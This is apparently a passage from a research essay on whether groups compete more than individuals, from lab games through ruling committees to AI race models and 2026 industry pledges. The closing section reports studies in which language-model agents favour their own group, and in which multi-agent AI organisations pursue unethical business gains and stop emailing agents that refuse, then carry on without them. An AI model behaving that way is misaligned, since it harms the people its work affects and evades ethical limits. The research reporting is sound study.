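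*Empathy with the other group* may be easier to encourage. Cohen and Insko describe an experiment in which members of three-person groups first did a writing exercise, some with empathy for the other group, some with empathy for their own, and some from an objective standpoint. The groups then played one round of the game with a safe way out. Cohen and Insko count empathy for the other group among the methods they have found to promote cooperation.

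Malhotra and Liyanage ran a field study in Sri Lanka with Tamil and Sinhalese students who had attended a four-day peace workshop. A year later, these students reported more empathy for the other group than students who had not attended, and gave more money to a charity that helped the other group. But they donated privately, without pressure from their own side, and a student who gives generously alone might still hesitate to argue for generosity in front of teammates.

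### Which remedies reach which motive?

The table sorts the remedies by the motive they should affect, judging by the payoffs and the experiments.

| Remedy | Effect on fear | Effect on greed | Tests with groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk between the sides | Strong when fear is the only motive | Weak, unless a broken promise has a later cost | Several, with conflicting results |
| Very low payoff for mutual competition | None in Chicken, where competing offers no protection | Reduces it | One experiment |
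| Taking turns to choose | Reduces it for the side that moves second | Reduces it for the side that moves first | One experiment |
| Neutral third party | Should reduce it | Should reduce it if the third party can impose a settlement | No test of the gap itself |
| Less common fate within each side | Reduces it in those facing the group | Reduces it within the group | Two experiments in one article |
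| Shared category | Probably reduces it | May give it more opportunity | One experiment |
| Empathy with the other group | Unclear | Probably reduces it | One experiment |

One remedy from earlier experiments affects both motives, and another affects mainly greed. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction*, Insko, Schopler and colleagues found that expecting further rounds made groups less competitive and more trusting, but did not make individuals less competitive. Freeing leaders from accountability seems to weaken the pressure to gain at the other side's expense, but only one experiment shows this, and only for guilt-prone leaders, who cooperated 98% of the time when unaccountable and 63% when accountable.

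Remedies that build trust can backfire, because a greedy group may compete if it expects its opponent to cooperate. Combining reassurance with a penalty for exploitation should avoid this. Kagel's games come closest to this combination, because opponents could talk and exploitation could hurt a team in later rounds. Almost every team cooperated at first. A direct test would vary talk and later consequences separately, in both groups and individuals.

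These remedies are also hard to put into practice. *Reducing intergroup conflict through the consideration of future consequences* describes most interventions from basic social psychology as "indirect and impractical to implement outside laboratory settings". An experimenter can change the payoffs, decide who moves first and choose the leaders, but rival groups would have to agree on such changes, and the distrust and greed that the changes are meant to reduce could prevent that.

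## Do committees that govern states and firms behave like laboratory groups?

The standard experiments compare groups with individuals who act only for themselves, but even a sole ruler acts for other people. Those people share in the results and may praise or blame her for them, and her opponents know they are dealing with a state. To test whether having a committee in charge makes a difference, we need to compare the committee with a single leader who acts for the same group.

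The usual gap between groups and individuals combines the difference between a private individual and a leader with the difference between a leader and a committee. Suppose that private individuals compete 40% of the time, leaders 60% and committees 65%. The usual experiment would find a gap of 25 points, but replacing a leader with a committee would add only 5 points. If leaders also competed 40% of the time, that replacement would add all 25.

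Laboratory evidence is mixed on how much of the gap between groups and individuals comes from deciding as a committee and how much from deciding on behalf of others. Pinter and colleagues found that leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals, so part of the gap can arise without a committee. In Cooper and Kagel's study, people who chose for a silent partner behaved much like individuals, so more of the gap may come from deciding as a committee. Teams began less cooperative than these single deciders and ended more cooperative, so whether a committee or a single leader cooperates more may depend on experience.

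### From the laboratory to the cabinet room

The table lists the main ways ruling committees differ from laboratory groups and how each should affect the gap between a committee and a single leader.

| | Laboratory group | Ruling committee | Likely effect on the gap | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquaintance** | Strangers | Colleagues who must go on working together | Larger if members want to look loyal, smaller if they know what colleagues really want | Accountability, but not long acquaintance |
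| **Rank** | Equal members | Often a dominant chair or president | Smaller, because the committee resembles a single leader | Yes, for biases in judgement |
| **Stakes** | A few dollars | Lives, territory or a company's survival | Smaller if mutual competition is ruinous, larger if members become more fearful | Only with small payments |
| **Past** | None, or a few rounds | Years of dealings with the same rival | Smaller after profitable cooperation, larger after betrayal | Learning over several opponents, but not old rivalries |
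| **Advice** | None from outside | Officials, officers and lawyers | Smaller, because a single leader hears arguments too | Partly, in records of US presidents |
| **Factions** | Members usually earn the same | Members represent departments, parties or investors | Either way, depending on who can block a decision | Voting rules, but not factions |
| **Selection** | Mostly students | People who have competed for their positions | Unclear, because single leaders have competed for office too | Only with elites as individuals |

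A leader who consults advisers falls between a single decision maker and a committee. Haney, Herzberg and Wilson (1992) started from a model in which one person decides whether a nation goes to war, then added advisers whose recommendations the leader could accept or reject. They tested the model's predictions in the laboratory.

*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) examines 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how hawkish, or inclined to use force, each of 1,134 decision-makers was. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the presidents' own views. A president may call in hawks when he is already leaning towards force, so the records can't fully separate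 the effect of advice from the choice of advisers. Still, it would be misleading to treat these presidents as individuals who decided alone.

Experienced decision-makers may also be tougher than students to begin with. In the ultimatum game, 102 policy and business elites, with an average of 21 years' experience in diplomacy or policy strategy, rejected low offers more often than undergraduates and members of the public did, even though rejecting an offer costs the responder money. The elites played as individuals, however, so the result doesn't show whether a committee of them would be tougher than one of them deciding alone.

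Other comparisons between elites and the public make it less worrying to use ordinary participants. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 162 treatments that researchers had tried on both groups, Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two make decisions. The evidence covers how people respond to information and incentives, but not the habits that members of a real committee acquire by working together.

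Laboratory representatives tend to assume that their own side wants them to be tough. Real officials misread their public too, but they don't clearly overestimate how tough it wants them to be. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official who makes this mistake might avoid a confrontation, but might equally turn down a cooperative agreement.

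Realistic detail may weaken the effect. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, varied the amount of context in survey experiments and found that treatments had smaller effects when participants had more detail to consider. If the same is true of games between groups, the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals will be larger in an experiment with a bare table of payoffs than in a cabinet room, where members also have to think about allies, budgets and the next election.

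A long rivalry could also change which remedies work. Cohen and Insko recommend empathy with the other group, among other methods, on the basis of laboratory games. But in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) asked people in China and the United States to take the other country's perspective, and this often led to escalation instead of cooperation. Someone who imagines how a rival sees things may conclude that the rival is frightened, or that it is determined to win.

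Company boards also differ from cabinets in the laws that apply to them. Company law generally requires directors to act in the company's interest, which makes something like the in-group-favouring norm a legal duty. Competition law forbids some behaviour that would count as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, such as agreeing with a rival to keep prices high. These laws apply whether a board or one dominant founder makes the decisions, so fierce competition between firms is not evidence that boards are more competitive than individuals.

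### Do committees correct hawkish judgements?

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on whether groups correct biases that can push foreign policy towards conflict:

- *Reactive devaluation* means thinking less of a proposal because the adversary made it.
- *Intentionality bias* means being too ready to see other people's actions as deliberate.
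- *Risk-seeking over losses* means gambling to avoid a certain loss. Suppose a government will lose one province if it stops fighting, while fighting on carries a 60% chance of losing two and a 40% chance of losing none. It may fight on even though its average loss would then be 1.2 provinces.

Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither hierarchical groups nor groups of equals significantly reduced them, and diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones. This is the closest test of whether rank matters, and it provides no evidence that a committee of equals would judge better than a leader with subordinates.

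In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the results to the war in Ukraine. He suggested that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation probably wouldn't reduce this tendency. This is a reasonable inference about one bias, but it doesn't show that a committee would have ordered the invasion, because its members might have had different aims from Putin's.

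The experiments also do not rule out a discontinuity effect, because groups can be more competitive overall even if they are no more biased than individuals. Researchers usually measure a bias as the difference between responses to two versions of a problem, such as the same peace proposal from an adversary or from one's own side. Suppose individuals accept the proposal 60% of the time from their own side and 45% from the adversary, while groups accept it 50% and 35% of the time. Both would have a bias of 15 points, but the groups would accept the proposal less often whichever side it came from.

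More direct evidence suggests that groups see their opponents differently than individuals do. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) asked groups and individuals to assess an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm. Some participants then saw costly signals, actions a side would be reluctant to take if it were bluffing. Groups initially thought the adversary was more resolute than individuals did, and new information changed their minds less.

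How this affects conflict depends on the situation. In Chicken, a group that expects its opponent to stand firm has a reason to give way, but in an arms race it may decide that it needs more weapons. The slower updating is a clearer problem, because a rival that wants to show its intentions have changed may have to do more to convince a committee than to convince one person. Cooper and Kagel's teams were also slower to abandon mutual competition, although they had to agree on a new choice as well as change their beliefs.

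Deliberation may also calm decision-makers. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that people favour retaliation when they follow their intuitions and diplomacy when they think carefully. They support this with an experiment on time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. A committee that meets several times before acting might therefore be more cautious than a leader who reacts at once. But this benefit would come from the time taken rather than the number of people, since a leader can also wait a day and a committee can meet in a panic.

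### When more decision-makers make fewer mistakes

Brad LeVeck and Neil Narang gave a more optimistic account of groups in *The Democratic Peace and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They argued that democracies rarely, if ever, fight each other because they usually involve more people in foreign policy, and because larger groups make fewer errors when they bargain in a crisis.

In a 2018 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, LeVeck of UC Merced used ultimatum games to compare larger groups, which voted on what to offer and accept, with individuals, small groups and foreign policy experts. The larger groups could avoid costly breakdowns in bargaining more often than even individual experts.

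Suppose, for example, that a responder will reject anything below 40 credits out of 100. Each member of the proposing side estimates this minimum with an error that has a standard deviation of 10 credits, and the side offers its average estimate plus a safety margin of 5. In the first column of figures, members' errors are independent and average out to zero. In the second, everyone also underestimates the minimum by 10 credits.

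| Number of people whose estimates are averaged | Chance of rejection with independent errors | Chance of rejection with a shared underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 69% |
| Three | 19% | 81% |
| Nine | 7% | 93% |

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it makes a shared error appear more consistently, so LeVeck and Narang's result can be compatible with that of Kertzer and colleagues. The hawkish biases push most people in the same direction, so adding members doesn't cancel them out. A committee should help most when its members have different information and form their own views before they hear anyone else's.

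Earlier experiments found that groups demand a larger share than individuals in the ultimatum game. This can be consistent with LeVeck and Narang's results, because a group that judges the responder's limit well can demand more and still fail less often. How a group decides also matters. Voting can combine many separate opinions, while a small group that talks until it agrees may adopt the opinion of its toughest member, as Robert and Carnevale's groups tended to do. Many cabinets and boards are more like the small group, especially when a few senior people settle the matter beforehand.

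Blagden (2019), in *Do Democracies Possess the Wisdom of Crowds*, accepts that crowds can judge well but doubts that this explains peace between democracies. Millions of people may vote, but the few they elect make the decisions, and a small elected group can misjudge an adversary as easily as a small unelected one. Blagden suggests that an autocracy run by a politburo with several independent voices might do about as well as a coalition government.

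He also points out that many of the most important choices, such as war or peace, have only two options and no discoverable right answer. Having only two options is the weaker part of this objection. If nine people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 73% of the time. But if people disagree about what the country should want, there may be no correct answer to find.

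Larger groups also have more people or institutions that can block a decision, which makes it harder to act on a good assessment. Blagden therefore expects effectiveness to rise with group size and then fall. A veto can preserve competition as well as cooperation, as in the two-person teams that played repeatedly.

#### Voting rules

*Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) studies groups in a bluffing game. As in poker, a side that challenges its opponent can gain if the opponent concedes but risks a loss otherwise. In the model, members of a group have the same basic interests but value the outcomes slightly differently, and a voting rule turns their preferences into one choice.

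The decision rule can greatly affect how often a committee starts a challenge. Suppose each member of a five-person committee favours a challenge with probability 60%, independently of the others. The committee will start one 68% of the time under majority rule, 8% of the time if the decision must be unanimous, and 99% of the time if any one member can start it alone. Real members may vote differently once they know the rule, and the model allows for this.

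Kim and colleagues varied the payoffs, group size and voting rule in their experiment. Participants' behaviour was inconsistent with a standard equilibrium for perfectly rational players but broadly fitted the model of group voting. *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, another version of the paper, explains that collective choice can increase or decrease bluffing, depending on the payoffs. Different kinds of committee should therefore behave quite differently in the same crisis.

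### Juntas, party leaderships and strongmen

Political scientists have also compared how often different kinds of dictatorship start military conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks argues that some dictators answer to regime insiders, who can punish or remove them for a foreign policy the insiders dislike. She divides dictatorships by whether insiders have this power and whether the regime is civilian or military.

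| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders can hold the leader to account** | Machine | Junta |
| **Insiders can't** | Boss | Strongman |

Weeks expects civilian insiders to be more sceptical of force than military officers. Bosses and strongmen have nobody to restrain them, and she argues that the way they reach power favours people willing to use violence. In her data, machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while strongmen were the dictators most likely to start military disputes.

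Bosses seem at least as warlike as machines, and strongmen at least as warlike as juntas, even though machines and juntas are closer to government by committee. We would not expect this if collective rule itself made states more competitive. Other research on military rule also finds that strongmen start more international wars than officers who rule as a group. The difference between machines and juntas suggests that it matters who the insiders are as well as whether they have power.

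Weeks's later book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, covers the Argentine junta at the time of the Falklands War and Japan's military government before and during the Second World War. Collective leadership did not prevent either country from starting a disastrous war. It also covers Saddam Hussein and Joseph Stalin, whose close associates had little power to overrule them.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of having several decision-makers, for several reasons:

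- *The categories don't count people.* A machine may have a dominant party leader, and a boss may hold cabinet meetings. What separates them is whether insiders can punish the leader.
- *Different systems produce different leaders.* If violent people are more likely to become strongmen, they might also have been warlike as members of a junta.
- *Leaders face different risks.* A strongman may have more reason to fear exile, prison or assassination after losing office, and may fight to avoid losing it.
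- *Conflict can shape the regime.* A country with dangerous neighbours may give more power to its army or to one leader, so the danger could cause both the form of government and the wars.

In *Institutions of the offensive* (2006), a study of military disputes from 1950 to 1992, Brian Lai and Dan Slater argue that researchers have paid too much attention to whether one person or an institution makes the decisions, and too little to the other institutions a regime depends on. A ruling party, for instance, can help a government control opposition at home as well as constrain its leader. If regimes without such a party start disputes because they are insecure, adding members to the ruling committee wouldn't make disputes less likely.

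Researchers could test whether institutions weaken the connection between a leader's willingness to fight and what the state does. *Checks and Balances*, a political science course text, uses Weeks's argument to predict that machines restrain a hawkish leader as well as democracies do, and that juntas, bosses and strongmen restrain one less well. This test would account for differences between leaders, but it would still compare different countries facing different threats.

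Following one country through a change of leadership avoids some of these problems. When Stalin died in March 1953, a group of his associates took over, and the Korean War ended with an armistice that July. But the United States had also changed presidents in January, and both sides had been negotiating for almost two years. We can't tell from a single case like this how much the change to collective leadership mattered.

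### Does it matter whether one person or several decide?

Accountability can make a leader either more peaceful or more warlike. In a laboratory experiment on bargaining and war, leaders of democratic groups were more likely than leaders of autocratic groups to choose conflict over a negotiated settlement. Once a war had begun, they were less willing to settle, and they put more effort into the last round. Groups punished democratic leaders for defeat more often than they punished autocratic leaders, but democratic leaders gained little from victory. A leader who will lose office after a defeat has a reason to avoid war, but once at war she has a reason to keep fighting for a win. Weeks's civilian insiders seem to restrain leaders because they are already sceptical of force.

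Accountability for promises may be more useful than accountability for results. In *Cooperating Through Leaders*, Levine, Modica and Rustichini (2025) model a prisoner's dilemma between two groups whose leaders make recommendations and promises. Each group has its own leader, who shares its preferences, and both groups have a common leader, who cares about everyone's welfare. If the common leader faces a large enough penalty for breaking a promise, she can bring about cooperation by moving last. When she doesn't move last, cooperation is still likely if the group leaders also face large penalties for broken promises. This result is theoretical, and rival states seldom have a common leader or anyone who can impose such penalties.

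The evidence doesn't support a general rule that government by committee makes rivalry either worse or better. Committees probably have an advantage when their members' errors are independent, and the comparisons between dictatorships give some reason to prefer leaders whom civilian insiders can remove. But groups appear to share the hawkish biases of individuals and to be slower to revise a first impression of an adversary. Replacing one ruler with several should therefore matter less than who the members are, who can block a decision, and what their own side will punish them for.

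## What does the effect suggest about rival committees that control powerful AI?

No published experiment appears to compare committees with single leaders in a contest over powerful AI, so applying the discontinuity effect to such a contest means extrapolating from games that people, mostly students, played for small sums. The conclusion depends heavily on which game the contest resembles, because groups don't compete more than individuals in every game.

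### Would the rivals rather race or hold back together?

Most theoretical work on this subject is about a race to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. A side cooperates by pausing or taking full precautions, and competes by racing ahead.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

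Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But if all *n* teams are equally cautious, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its system is now riskier by ε. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 1.

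| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |

With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 if both take full precautions, but 0.25 if both cut precautions to the level where the gain and loss balance. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both end up worse off because each tries to get ahead.

Group psychology could affect the risk in this model by raising enmity. If committees cared slightly more than single leaders about beating their rivals, so that enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk in a two-team race would rise from zero to 17%. But nobody has measured whether committees that control AI feel more enmity than single leaders would.

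*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) claims that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would not be a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that this would make a race extremely dangerous even for the leader. Its rival might attack to stop the project, the leader might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower, and whoever controlled the system could overthrow the leader's own government. Both states should therefore prefer to hold back together, and each should race only if it expects the other to. This makes the contest an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma.

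Their example gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their argument works only if the racer gets 2 and the other side gets 0. With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

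Elsewhere they describe a case that requires far more trust. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and considers that just as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. Ordinary suspicion between groups could easily start a race in this case, though it would hardly matter in the first example.

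The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for both kinds of game. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends mainly on how *C*, the harm from losing control, compares with the benefit of winning safely.

A simplified version with two equally capable states shows how the game changes. Suppose the loser gets nothing, a side that races always beats one that holds back, and two sides that make the same choice are equally likely to win. A side that races alone then earns 0.85 − 0.15*C*.

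| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race while the other holds back (T) | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| Both hold back (R) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race (P) | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| Hold back while the other races (S) | −0.15 | −0.60 | −1.50 |
| Confidence in the other's restraint needed to hold back | No level is enough | 63% | 27% |

When losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once *C* is above about 2.3, a side does better by holding back if the other does too, so its only reason to race is fear that the other will.

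The laboratory evidence gives some reason to worry about committees if the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, since groups were more willing than individuals to exploit a cooperator. The evidence is more hopeful if they are in an assurance game, where all of Bornstein and Gilula's groups reached the best joint outcome after meeting the other side.

A strong wish to come out ahead could still cause a race. When *C* is 4, a side that races alone gives up 0.25 of payoff but gains an average lead of 0.85. A committee willing to sacrifice about 0.3 units of its own payoff for each unit of lead would therefore race even against a rival it fully trusted.

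The payoffs also depend on what each committee believes. If one thinks *C* is 1 and the other thinks it is 4, the second may hold back because it wrongly believes both are in an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as very harmful. They cite expert statements and opinion polls, but these don't show what the people in charge believe.

Uncertainty may make rival states more willing to pause. In the full model, pausing is rational for states in a wider range of cases when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. The groups in Gong and colleagues' study also cooperated more under uncertainty, but cooperating protected them, while a state that pauses is still exposed to a rival that races to build superintelligence.

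In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a further restraint, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States can threaten to sabotage a rival's most destabilising AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, which might deter them all from starting such projects. If *C* is 1 and a sabotaged racer gets nothing, a 29% or so chance of sabotage would remove the gain from racing against a restrained rival.

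This threat resembles the very harsh version of Chicken, in which groups were no more competitive than individuals, but rival states would know much less precisely how badly mutual competition would hurt them. Katzke and Futerman treat the same incentive to attack as a danger, because a state might launch a limited strike and fail to contain the war that followed. Committees also seem as prone as individuals to see accidents as deliberate, so a committee might mistake a technical failure for sabotage.

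### A decisive lead or a series of rounds?

A race for a decisive advantage resembles a single encounter, because the loser may never be able to respond. Groups have looked least cooperative in single encounters, and even experienced teams were less likely than individuals to cooperate in a round they knew was the last. A series of product releases, safety incidents and talks is more like repeated play, in which the Ohio State teams came to cooperate more than individuals.

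A description can affect rivals even if they disagree about whether it is true. With the Ohio State payoffs, cooperation can be worthwhile only if there is at least a 70% chance of another round. If two committees both saw a 40% chance that the next system would settle the contest, they would see only a 60% chance of another round and would have reason to compete, however much they trusted each other. If they put the chance of the contest ending at 10%, they could gain by cooperating. Leaders who persuade their colleagues that the next system will be decisive may therefore make a race more likely, even if they are wrong.

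Rival committees may also find it harder to learn than the Ohio State teams did. Those teams changed their behavior mostly when they met a new opponent, but the United States and China, or two leading AI companies, face the same rival for years. A new government or chief executive might give them something like a fresh start, but nobody has tested whether groups treat such changes as one. The teams' early mistakes also cost them a few dollars, whereas a serious loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to try again.

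### Leads, secrecy and inspections

Real rivals may not be equally advanced. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing is most likely when the two sides are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. If one side is further ahead, it may pause to avoid a catastrophe while the other races to overtake it.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that a narrow lead is dangerous. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 100%. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 80%, and one that is ahead by 0.2 chooses 20%.

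In the 2025 power experiment, the gap between groups and individuals was also largest when the sides were equal. The similarity may be a coincidence, because "power" in that experiment meant control over earnings, not a lead in a race.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams generally take more risks when they know more about capabilities. For two teams, with µ and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, and 67% if each team knows only its own or if everyone's capability is public.

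This doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because knowing whether a rival is keeping an agreement is different from knowing how advanced it is. But a single inspection may reveal both. Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes secrets that matter for a state's security.

They expect this problem to be smaller for an agreement limited to superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that outsiders can see from a distance. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread the work across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

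Where fear is the only reason to race, even imperfect inspections can help. When *C* is 4, a committee needs to be 63% confident that its rival is holding back before it will hold back itself. Suppose it starts at 50%, and inspectors catch a cheating rival 60% of the time. One clean report then raises its confidence to 71%, because 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71. A committee that changes its mind slowly, as groups did when they assessed an adversary's resolve, might need a second report.

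When *C* is 1, however, a committee learns from a clean report that its rival is vulnerable. Groups were especially willing to exploit vulnerable opponents, so an agreement would also need a penalty for racing.

### Whom do the committees answer to?

A company's board answers to shareholders, and a government may answer to voters or a ruling party. Accountability to teammates made the Southampton students more competitive. Similar accountability might push an AI committee towards racing if its members believe that shareholders want market share or that the party wants supremacy.

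Other audiences may want restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. A government that expected these voters to reward caution would have a reason to hold back.

An official who pauses alone is still easy to accuse of disloyalty. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would benefit China, and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion. A mutual agreement would protect officials from this charge, because they could present the other side's restraint as a concession they had won.

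Katzke and Futerman expect a racing state to develop superintelligence quickly and in secret, without public input. Members of the committee could then see which colleagues argued for racing, but the public and the rival could not. If the two laboratory findings on accountability and identifiability combine as expected, being visible only to colleagues creates the strongest pressure to compete.

### Pledges and agreements in 2026

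Several events of 2026 illustrate parts of this reasoning, but they don't test it, because nobody can observe what the same companies and governments would have done under a different kind of leadership.

In February, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A side that fears being the only one to cooperate might well adopt such a rule. But a company that pauses alone can lose customers and investors whether a board or a single owner runs it, so commercial pressure could explain the change without any group psychology.

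In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

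The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI looks a little like leading by example in a repeated game, but a company gives up much less by letting evaluators in than by pausing. The statements also came from individual executives, who may have wanted to reassure customers or regulators, so they are weak evidence of how committees behave.

Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Such promises should work better if the companies are in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

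The United States also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue between the two governments, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help each side distinguish accidents from attacks, and repeated meetings might give both governments more reason to consider their future dealings. But they were also negotiating over trade, which gave them other reasons to want an agreement.

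### Would AI delegates show the effect?

Committees may ask AI systems for advice or let them negotiate. No study appears to have compared groups of language models with single models in a prisoner's dilemma between two sides, but several recent experiments are similar.

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had six copies of the same small language model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in three kinds of tournament. In the first, each copy played for its own score. In the second, the copies were split into two teams of three, played only members of the other team and tried to earn the highest team score. In the third, they played teammates as well as opponents and tried to do well both individually and as a team. The table shows how often they cooperated.

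| Language model | Playing for itself | Playing for a team against another team | Combined tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The closest test of the discontinuity effect is a comparison of the first two columns of results. Only Phi4 cooperated less when it played for a team, while Cogito cooperated more. Tonini and Galke attribute the higher rates for Qwen3 and Phi4 in the combined tournament mainly to cooperation between teammates, so those rates are not evidence that teams cooperated more with each other. Each copy of a model chose alone, without discussion or a vote, and each model played only five tournaments of each kind.

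A language model's loyalty to its group may depend on what it has seen the group do. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in societies of eight agents, divided into two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made one-off decisions, some of which let it keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the member of the other group.

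| Language model | Effect of the group label when giving is free | Effect of the label when giving is costly | Extra effect of ten rounds of history when giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

For the first three models, the label had less influence and shared history had more once being generous meant giving something up. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism. Chen also gave the fifteen OpenAI models invented histories. Favouritism fell to about zero when the history described equal sharing, and reversed when it described the agent's own group favouring the other side. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, responded strongly to a history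 of polarised groups.

This pattern resembles the in-group-favouring norm, though a language model need not feel a duty to follow it. An AI delegate that reads records of a committee favouring its own side might start to do the same. However, the size of the effect is fragile, as rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen's experiment also had agents divide points between individuals, so it measured favouritism and not competition between groups.

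In a related study, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), 64 agents divided points between two others, and in some runs they believed that the other group was human. If an agent gives up nothing by favouring its own group in such a task, the result may overstate how much it would favour that group when doing so requires a sacrifice.

A group of language models can behave less ethically than a single model, even without a rival. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with single models on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks in which unethical choices could improve business results. On average, the groups achieved better business results but scored lower on ethics.

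With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on a seven-point ethics scale. When Shen and colleagues excluded cases in which the AI refused the task, the difference was still 2.27 points. If some agents in an organisation refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. This resembles Morgan and Tindale's groups, in which a lone cooperator usually lost the argument.

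The comparison changes several things at once, because the organisations divided the work among specialists as well as discussing it. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to agents that focused on narrow tasks and overlooked ethical limits. A committee advised by such an organisation might therefore get a more ruthless plan than a single model would give it, even if no agent was loyal to the committee.

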